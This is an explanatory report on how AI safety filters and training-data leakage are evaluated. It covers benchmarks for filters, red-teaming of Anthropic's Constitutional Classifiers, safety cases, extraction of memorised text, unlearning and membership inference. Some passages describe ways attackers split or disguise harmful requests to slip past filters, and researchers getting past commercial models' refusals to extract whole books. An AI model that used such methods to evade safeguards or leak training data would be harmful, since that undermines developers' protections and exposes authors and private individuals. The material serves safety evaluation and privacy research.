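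General-purpose models can compete with dedicated filters when the material includes images and sound. They took two of the top three places in *Omni-UBench* (2026), which scores safety, utility and reliability separately because a filter can get a high safety score by flagging almost everything. On text, Hu found that four dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

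Public test items may also have ended up in the filters' training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

Performance also varies by language. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African languages and cultures, every family of filters scored best in English, where the strongest reached 98.56. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) measured how often 61 configurations of closed models gave in to harmful requests in ten languages, and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. That study tested the models' refusals, which may not follow the same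 pattern as separate filters. It also reported that some of the most extreme results came from bad translations of the requests.

Some differences between filters come from different definitions of harm. ShieldGemma misses most of the harmful items in the BeaverTails benchmark because its policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails covers 14. Hu's seven benchmarks also differ in what they label. One labels prompts, another labels a prompt together with its answer, and a third labels actions as moral or immoral. For statements about social groups, Hu dropped those with middling toxicity scores, which made the labels cleaner but probably removed the hardest cases.

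*Poly-Guard* (2025) takes its definitions from published rules rather than a filter maker's own list. On its test set based on the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478, but its scores on 27 categories ranged from 0.053 to 0.821. The average would be of little use to a company concerned with one of the weak categories. Llama Guard's maker did not design it to enforce the AI Act, so a low score may reflect a different purpose as much as poor quality.

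### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters against universal jailbreaks. It calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

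None of the 113 reports that attackers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. The prototype filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be usable as a product.

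Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. They added 0.38 percentage points of refusals, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The same method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the broader list of forbidden content from the first test. The low refusal figure therefore partly reflects a narrower policy, and it was measured on different filters from those that held up for thousands of hours.

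Cunningham and colleagues later tested successors to this design. They had found that attackers could split or disguise harmful material so that neither the question nor the answer looked suspicious alone, so the newer systems judge the whole exchange. The final version checks all traffic with a probe and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

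| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals of live traffic | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output filters) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

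The cost savings are large and easy to verify, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four, so the difference could partly be luck. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

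The result also depends on who attacks the system. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic built these systems, designed the tests and graded the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI also red-teamed versions of them.

### What each layer contributes

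Switching off one layer at a time shows how much each contributes. Sharma and colleagues did something similar by adding layers one by one and replaying a sample of the red-teamers' prompts:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The first rate is low probably because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The output filter appears to contribute only 1.5 points, but few attacks were left for it to stop. If it had been added before the input filter, it might have stopped most of the same attacks and seemed more valuable. Testing the model with only the output filter would show how much the two overlap. The attacks were also replayed, so the rates may understate what an adaptive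 attacker could achieve.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates usually makes them look safer together than they are. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But filters with similar training tend to miss the same attacks. For miss rates a and b, and a correlation r between the misses, the share that gets past both is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

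With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters together miss 5.5%, more than five times the rate you get by multiplying their individual miss rates. With a correlation of 1, the second filter catches nothing that the first one misses.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a classifier. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes very little compute to run. A buyer choosing a second filter should therefore test it on the attacks the first one misses, because its performance on those matters more than its average score.

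### From test results to a safety argument

A developer still has to decide whether a given set of results is good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK institute published in February 2025, gives five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that maintain protection over time.
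3. Gather evidence, such as red-team results and tests on existing datasets, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Appendix 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice also deals with evidence that mitigations work.

The written justification can be a *safety case*, a structured argument that divides a broad safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example for a hypothetical developer. The example's main claim is that the developer's assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

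The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer each one, and the developer records how many they succeed with over time. It tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer measures how long a second team needs to get around a ban. The main team keeps working after each offence, but the developer adds that time to its total.

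These hours go into a model of how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose an amateur with an unprotected assistant would need 120 answers over 60 days to reach a certain chance of success. If getting 120 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the amateur reaches the same chance only after 100 days. Experts estimate how many people would attempt such an attack each year, how long they would persist and how much damage a success would do. The developer combines these estimates into an expected yearly harm and compares that figure with its limit.

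The safety case also has to cover what happens after release. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a new universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a promise to respond within one month would be fast enough. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on, such as whether the red-teamers are more capable than the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

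Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause the harm. That makes it a bad fit for many privacy failures. If the shop's assistant gives a stranger one customer's address, slowing down the next 119 requests doesn't help that customer.

### Who chooses the policy?

In the institute's first step, developers can take their requirements from their own safety frameworks and usage policies. Critics can object that this lets developers choose the standard they are tested against. If a company forbids less, its filter has less to catch and may score better than a stricter competitor's.

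One argument for a written requirement is that it at least gives outsiders something definite to test and criticise. The AI Security Institute also sees value in sharing the justification with third parties and publishing a version, redacted if necessary. A single policy for all products would not work well, since a chemistry tutor and a shop's assistant should block different things. Some filters, including Nvidia's NemotronGuard, let users define their own risk categories, according to *TRACE* (2026).

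If companies tested their safeguards on common benchmarks, they would no longer decide alone what counts as harmful, although somebody would still have to decide. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on such benchmarks, with separate figures for each kind of biological risk and for false alarms on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way a model is offered, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

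An evaluator can also score a filter twice, once against the provider's policy and once against an outside list. Suppose the shop's policy forbids revealing customers' addresses but does not mention employees'. Its filter could enforce that policy perfectly and still let through a warehouse worker's home address, which would count as a miss only in the second score.

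## How much training text can be got back out of a model?

A filter can stop the shop's assistant from giving out a warehouse worker's address, but the model behind it may still contain the address if it was in the training data. Extraction tests measure how much of a model's training text it will reproduce.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A model has *memorised* a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can have memorised a passage even if no prompt reliably makes the model reproduce it.

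A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't prove memorisation. Almost any language model will finish "please do not hesitate to" with "contact us", whether or not it has seen a particular email that ends this way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a measure called counterfactual memorisation, in which a tester would, in principle, train one model with a passage and another without it, then compare how well each predicts the passage. Retraining a large model for every passage would cost far too much, so most testers prompt the finished model instead.

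### The standard test

The tester takes a 100-token passage from a training document, gives the model the first 50 tokens and lets it write the next 50. The model uses *greedy decoding*, picking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extracted if all 50 new tokens (roughly 38 words) match the original.

Checking whether a model's output repeats its training text requires the training data, which few developers publish. For closed models, testers can use a proxy, a public collection of text that the developer probably used. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nasr and colleagues used a proxy to test ChatGPT, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. A proxy misses anything memorised from sources outside it. Prompting with the opening of a text also works better on models that simply continue it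 than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it.

Comparing a model's output only with the document used to prompt it misses a lot of copying, even when the evaluator has the full training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with the beginnings of training documents and searched each model's whole training set for matches. Only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the prompted document, but 9.0–13.6% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training data.

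### One try or many

Most products do not use greedy decoding, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how many tries it takes to get a passage. As with repeated attacks, if one sample reproduces the passage with probability q, at least one of n independent samples does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. To reach probability p, the tester needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) samples. If q is 1%, about 230 samples give a 90% chance. If q is 0.1%, it takes about 2,300. A tester with access to the output probabilities can calculate q in a single pass through the passage, without drawing these samples.

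A one-shot greedy test records a passage as safe if the model's first choice differs from the original at even one token. Hayes and colleagues give an example from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the greedy output matched the passage, but the correct 37th token was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged from there. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

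They also tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, the internal mail of a bankrupt American energy company. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough samples, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. One-shot tests like the greedy one can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under repeated sampling.

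The greedy test can also overstate how much text someone could extract in only a few tries. When Hayes and colleagues counted a passage only if it was 99.9% certain to appear, it took more than 169 samples per passage to match the greedy rate for Pythia 2.8B. An extraction rate should therefore be reported with the number of tries, just as an attack success rate should. Hayes and colleagues suggest stricter limits for personal data than for stock phrases, since an attacker can often check a phone number or card number by other means and so needs to extract it only once.

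### Near copies

Exact matching also misses copies with a changed comma or spelling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a near copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements would turn it into the original. Near copies are far too numerous to check one by one, so the method follows the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near copy, and calculating it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

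For 10,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the extraction rates were:

| Test | Exact copies only | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test found about four times as many passages as the standard one. The extra matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because match rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model was trained.

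The gap can be wider for a single book. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extractable only when the test allowed near copies, and 1,289 of these had zero probability of being copied exactly. The differences were often as small as a space after a dash.

How much difference a test should allow between a model's output and the training text depends on the data. A novel is still recognisable with five tokens changed, but a phone number with one wrong digit is somebody else's number. Near copies are a problem for filters whatever the data. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reports that Ippolito and colleagues found lightly altered copies could get past a filter that blocked every exact repeat.

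### Ruling out predictable text

Testers can run the same test on text the model has never seen to find out how much of a result is due to the text being predictable. Hayes and colleagues did this with emails from a spam collection. Only 0.3% of the spam passages had a 90% chance of being produced by Pythia 2.8B within 500,000 samples, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. But spam differs from office email, and may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

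*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* sets a stricter rule. The unseen text should match the training text in source, format and length, and the tester should use it to set the threshold. Suppose a tester has 5,000 unseen passages and will accept a false positive rate of 1%. The tester ranks these passages by the probability the model gives them and uses the 50th-highest probability as the threshold. A training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have memorised the passage in a way this prompt didn't bring out.

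Cooper and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages from before and after OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff. When the model had to write only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, but it also matched 1.84% of the later passages. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore not evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

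Comparison with unseen text can also show that a prompt is poor evidence of memorisation. Some researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treat success as a sign that the model memorised it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have done so.

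### What makes a model memorise more

Early research identified the main reasons models reproduce training text. Carlini and colleagues extracted personal details from GPT-2 in 2021. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that models reproduce more of what they have memorised when given a longer opening. Lee and colleagues found that models are more likely to reproduce text that appears repeatedly in the training data. Hayes and colleagues confirmed this in Pythia 2.8B, using phone numbers that appeared in its training data with varying frequency. The greedy test understated the risk more for phone numbers that appeared more often.

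*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of training passages that language models memorise have ranged from 0.1% to 10%. Because the models and tests differ, a single figure for all language models is nearly meaningless.

### Books

Authors have sued several AI companies over the use of their books, which prompted researchers to measure extraction from individual works instead of averages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They chose half the books at random and the other half for reasons such as popularity or a connection to a lawsuit.

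They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. *Coverage* is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation above a chosen probability:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
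|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Across random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% on average, but it memorised a few famous books almost completely. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at a probability of at least 0.1% rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the opening was 800 tokens long instead of 50. This shows how much the model has memorised, but an attacker who wants someone's address will rarely have the 800 tokens that came before it.

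The tester supplies a fresh piece of the original each time, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book. To test whether a user could, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few characters of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding chapter headings where it tended to stop. They used a decoding method that tracks several probable continuations at once. The result matched the book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

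Cooper and colleagues later showed, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, that a model can memorise far more text than can practically be extracted from it. They set each book's threshold for memorisation from a newer book by the same author, which the model had not seen. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 samples per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book exactly. The least probable memorised passages in the study would take longer than the age of the universe to appear by random sampling. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and also appears within a realistic number of tries.

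Commercial models are harder to test because their makers disclose neither the training data nor, in most cases, the probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while the researchers had to get past refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order, so that chance or a shared plot could not explain a match. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

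| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still have memorized the rest. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% or less of most of the other books. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and every model failed at the first step.

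Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures don't describe current products. They do show that, despite the safeguards of the time, a user could extract about three-quarters of a book for less than $3, and nearly all of it for about $120. But they are poor evidence about private records, because a bestseller is copied and quoted in many places online, while a customer's address may appear only once.

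### What comes out without an attack

Barmina and colleagues compared these targeted tests with prompts that contained no training text. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. The share was 1.4–2.8% when the prompt was a sentence chosen to resemble the training data.

With no prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%. For three of the four combinations of model and training data, it was higher than when the model was prompted with the opening of a real training document. Most of this text was harmless boilerplate such as software licences and coding exercises. But some had occurred only once in the training data, even though repetition makes memorisation more likely. For one model, Comma, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long passage that had occurred only once.

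These were all *base models*, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training could raise or lower the rates.

### Scanning outputs for personal data

A tester can look for personal data by collecting many outputs and using a program to pick out anything that looks like an email address or phone number. Many of these will be invented, because a model that has just written "please send an email to" will nearly always add something that looks like an address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that also occur in the training data. Its researchers gave GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times, and the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

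A model that outputs a real email address may have guessed it rather than memorized it. If the prompt contains an employee's name and the company's web domain, the model can often infer the address from the usual pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore records the cues in the prompt alongside each match.

Another check is to run the same scan on people whose data the model was not trained on. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) did this with a model that had received further training on some of the Enron emails. The model recovered between 1.95% and 6.33% of the email addresses in those emails, depending on which part of the surrounding text it was given, but at most 0.12% of those in emails it had not been trained on. Guessing therefore explains very little of the result. The figures come from extra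 training on a small collection, so they are weak evidence of what a model retains from its original training.

These scans find strings with a recognisable format. They would miss a sentence that reveals a named person's illness, and they would treat a company's public contact address the same as a private one.

### Images

Image generators can also reproduce training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the best-known early test, in which Carlini and colleagues generated many images, picked out likely copies, and checked them with similarity measures or membership inference. They recovered 1,280 different training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They needed a searchable training set and several models trained on different parts of it, which an outsider testing a commercial generator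 wouldn't have.

Other researchers found copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Repeated images in the training data explained only part of the copying. The captions mattered about as much, and models that generate images without a text prompt copied far less. In 2023, Webster found a way to detect copying without generating images in bulk. These models normally refine an image over many steps, but Webster looked for prompts that produce a finished image in one step.

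According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), developers try to prevent copying during training, remove particular images afterwards, or steer the model away from them as it generates.

### Has the model really forgotten?

If the warehouse worker asks a provider to remove the address from its model, the sure way is to train a new model without it. That is very expensive, so researchers have developed *unlearning* methods that adjust the existing model. Testers divide the data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep.

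TOFU, a widely used benchmark, asks about invented authors, so the model can't have learned the answers anywhere else. MUSE uses news articles and books. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) lists four of its measures:

- whether the model still repeats the removed text word for word;
- whether it can still answer questions about that text;
- whether membership inference gives the same result as for a model retrained without the text;
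- how well the model still answers questions about the data it should keep.

On the third measure, the unlearned model should ideally match the retrained model. If it assigns the removed text a lower probability than a model that never saw the text would, that is a clue that the text was once in its training data.

A model that still holds the text can pass the first two measures, partly because testers often check only its greedy output. *Leak@k* (2025) sampled several answers to each question and found that supposedly unlearned models kept revealing the removed information. The paper's own unlearning method did much better, with almost no leaks on the TOFU benchmark after 128 tries.

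Compression can also bring back removed text. To save memory, companies often round a model's weights to a small number of allowed values, a step called quantisation. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other knowledge. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the company then rounds all weights down to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect this way, although a small change can survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. But a method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorisation low on MUSE even after rounding to 4 bits. A tester should still repeat the test on the compressed version customers will use.

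Newer benchmarks include such checks. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a recovery rate, the share of removed knowledge that three such methods bring back. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) also retrains the model briefly on the removed material and measures how quickly it learns. If the unlearned model learns faster than one that never saw the material, it probably kept some trace of it. The final score is not evidence either way, because any model will eventually learn the material.

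This comparison needs a second model trained without the removed data. Researchers can train one for a small experiment, but a provider is unlikely to do so for one worker's address. A tester could instead compare the probability the model gives the address with those it gives similar addresses that were never in the training data. If the worker's address still gets a much higher probability, the removal has probably failed, even if the address never appears in a reply.

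## Can a test show that a particular record was in the training data?

Comparing the warehouse worker's address with similar addresses is a simple form of membership inference, which can work even if the model never reproduces the record. A positive result can itself be harmful. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested models from Google's and Amazon's commercial machine-learning services, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records. Anyone who learns that a person's record is in such a dataset also learns that the person was in hospital.

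Authors use the same tests to look for evidence that a developer trained on their books, and developers use them to check how much their own models reveal about their training data.

### A score, a threshold and a comparison

The simplest test uses the model's *loss* on the record. For text, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, averaged over the record. Text from the training data tends to have a low loss because training raises the probability of its tokens. The tester sets a threshold and classifies every record with a loss below it as a *member* of the training set.

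Using the same loss threshold for every record works badly. A standard software licence will have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on that copy, while a poem full of rare names may have a high loss even if it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that most tests with a single threshold can't reliably distinguish easily predicted records that weren't in the training data from hard-to-predict records that were.

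*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) solved this by comparing the tested model's loss on each record with other models' losses on the same record. In its Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, the tester trains many comparison models on random parts of similar data, so that some are trained on the record and others aren't. The tester then measures each comparison model's loss on the record and fits one bell curve to the losses in each group. The score is the probability of the tested model's loss under the curve for models trained on the record, divided by its probability under the curve for the others.

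Suppose models trained with a certain customer's complaint have an average loss of 2.0 on it, models trained without it average 2.6, and losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the tested model's loss is 2.1, that value is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained with the complaint as if it was trained without it. For a licence text on which both groups average 0.5, the ratio is always about 1, so the tester learns nothing about whether the text was in the training data.

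### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to report how often a test was right on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues give an example of why this is a poor measure of privacy. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first would expose 1,000 people in a dataset of a million.

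The simple loss test had the same problem in practice when it was run on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it could tell that some images had *not* been in the training set, but it could not confidently identify any that had.

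Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The loss test's true positive rate at that level was zero. At low false positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many training records as earlier tests.

Many papers still summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, because it gives heavy weight to thresholds at which the test flags half of all non-members. The attack that exposes 1,000 people with certainty has an AUC of only about 0.51.

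### Early successes with language models

LiRA needs comparison models, and training even one large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so they turned to cheaper scores computed from the finished model's token probabilities. Several seemed to work well, with AUCs of about 0.8. To get records the models could not have seen, many researchers used text written after the training data was collected. In the WikiMIA benchmark, for example, the members are Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023.

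Duan, Suri and colleagues then tested five methods on models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, using held-out text from the same collection as non-members (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). Most results were close to chance. One explanation is that these models are trained on each text only about once, among an enormous number of others, so one text leaves little trace. Another is that non-members can closely resemble members, since a new news article may share many phrases with articles in the training set.

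The earlier successes came partly from the comparison sets. For example, a text that mentions an election in February 2023 can be ruled out of a 2017 collection without using a language model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramer examined eight published evaluation datasets and found that members and non-members came from different distributions. "Blind" tests, which use only the text and not the model, could outperform the published attacks on these datasets. An attack's high score on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that the model has leaked anything.

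In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built much more careful comparison sets for OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and length and, where possible, on date and quality. They also discarded candidate non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. As a check, they trained a blind classifier on word counts, and it got an average AUC of 0.50.

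On these sets, the best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. This method, one of the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The best of three methods trained on labelled members and non-members got the same score, but the trained methods did worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sets, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, while the best score on the original sets was 0.18 above chance.

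The average also combines very different scores for different kinds of text. The compression method scored 0.59 on data from the first and largest stage of training, and 0.78 on data from the middle stage, which included a curated set of school mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the mathematics rather than to the stage. A developer checking for benchmark questions in the training data may therefore have a better chance of detecting them than a person has of detecting a single web page.

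### Do stronger tests do better?

The low-compute methods might have failed only because they were weak. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and running LiRA on them.

LiRA beat chance, but under typical training conditions its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 across six model sizes, and larger models weren't consistently more exposed. Repetition mattered more than model size. When a small model saw half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. LiRA's AUC reached 0.797 on another model after ten passes over its data.

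The verdicts on individual records were also unstable, which is more troubling for anyone interested in one particular record. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model on the same texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. The AUC was about 0.75 every time. Yet with the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. Under a looser definition of instability, the verdicts on 39.8% of the members were unstable. A positive verdict on such a record may be correct, but training on the same data in a different order would often have reversed it.

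They also found no correlation between the records that LiRA identified and those that standard extraction could recover. A tester who has run only one kind of test therefore can't assume that the other would identify the same records.

The largest of these models had a billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. When the amount of training data was held fixed, attacks worked better on bigger models, so they might work better still on a much larger one. But the attacker in these experiments knew how the tested model was trained and could draw comparison data from the same source as the training data. Outsiders testing a closed model have neither advantage.

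### The argument that a test cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better attacks would not solve the problem for an author who wants to prove a case in court. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To convince a judge, the author must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer wrongly. The test needs a low false positive rate, with evidence for it.
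2. That rate describes a hypothetical situation. It is the chance that the test would flag this text in a model trained the same way but without it.
3. The author can't produce such models. The training set and the method are secret, and training would cost too much anyway.
4. The substitutes that researchers have proposed for these missing models do not measure the same rate.
5. So the author cannot show that the test is reliable enough.

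The fourth premise needs the most support, and Zhang and colleagues examine each substitute in turn. Text published after the model's training differs from the text being tested in date and topic. Even without such differences, a low false positive rate on other texts doesn't establish a low rate for this one. They imagine a text on which half of all models would have a low loss without having trained on it, while every other text has a high loss. The measured false positive rate would be zero, but the real rate for that text would be 50%.

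Text from just before and just after the cut-off date is more alike. But comparing the two helps only authors who published in that short window, and the developer may have collected the text of their website a year earlier. The official date may also be wrong.

An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts. This is a form of *dataset inference*, which Maini and colleagues proposed for testing whole collections. But final versions usually differ from drafts in quality, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability, because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter.

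Testing a whole collection makes a faint signal easier to detect, but it doesn't make the comparison between members and non-members any fairer. Suppose members score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members. That difference is lost in the noise for a single text, but averaged over 10,000 independent texts it is ten standard errors wide and almost impossible to miss. A difference in writing style that shifts the scores by the same amount becomes just as hard to miss.

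*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) also reports that the tests frequently flag records that merely resemble a training record. In court, a developer could defend itself by showing that the auditor's test flags close neighbours that were never in the training data.

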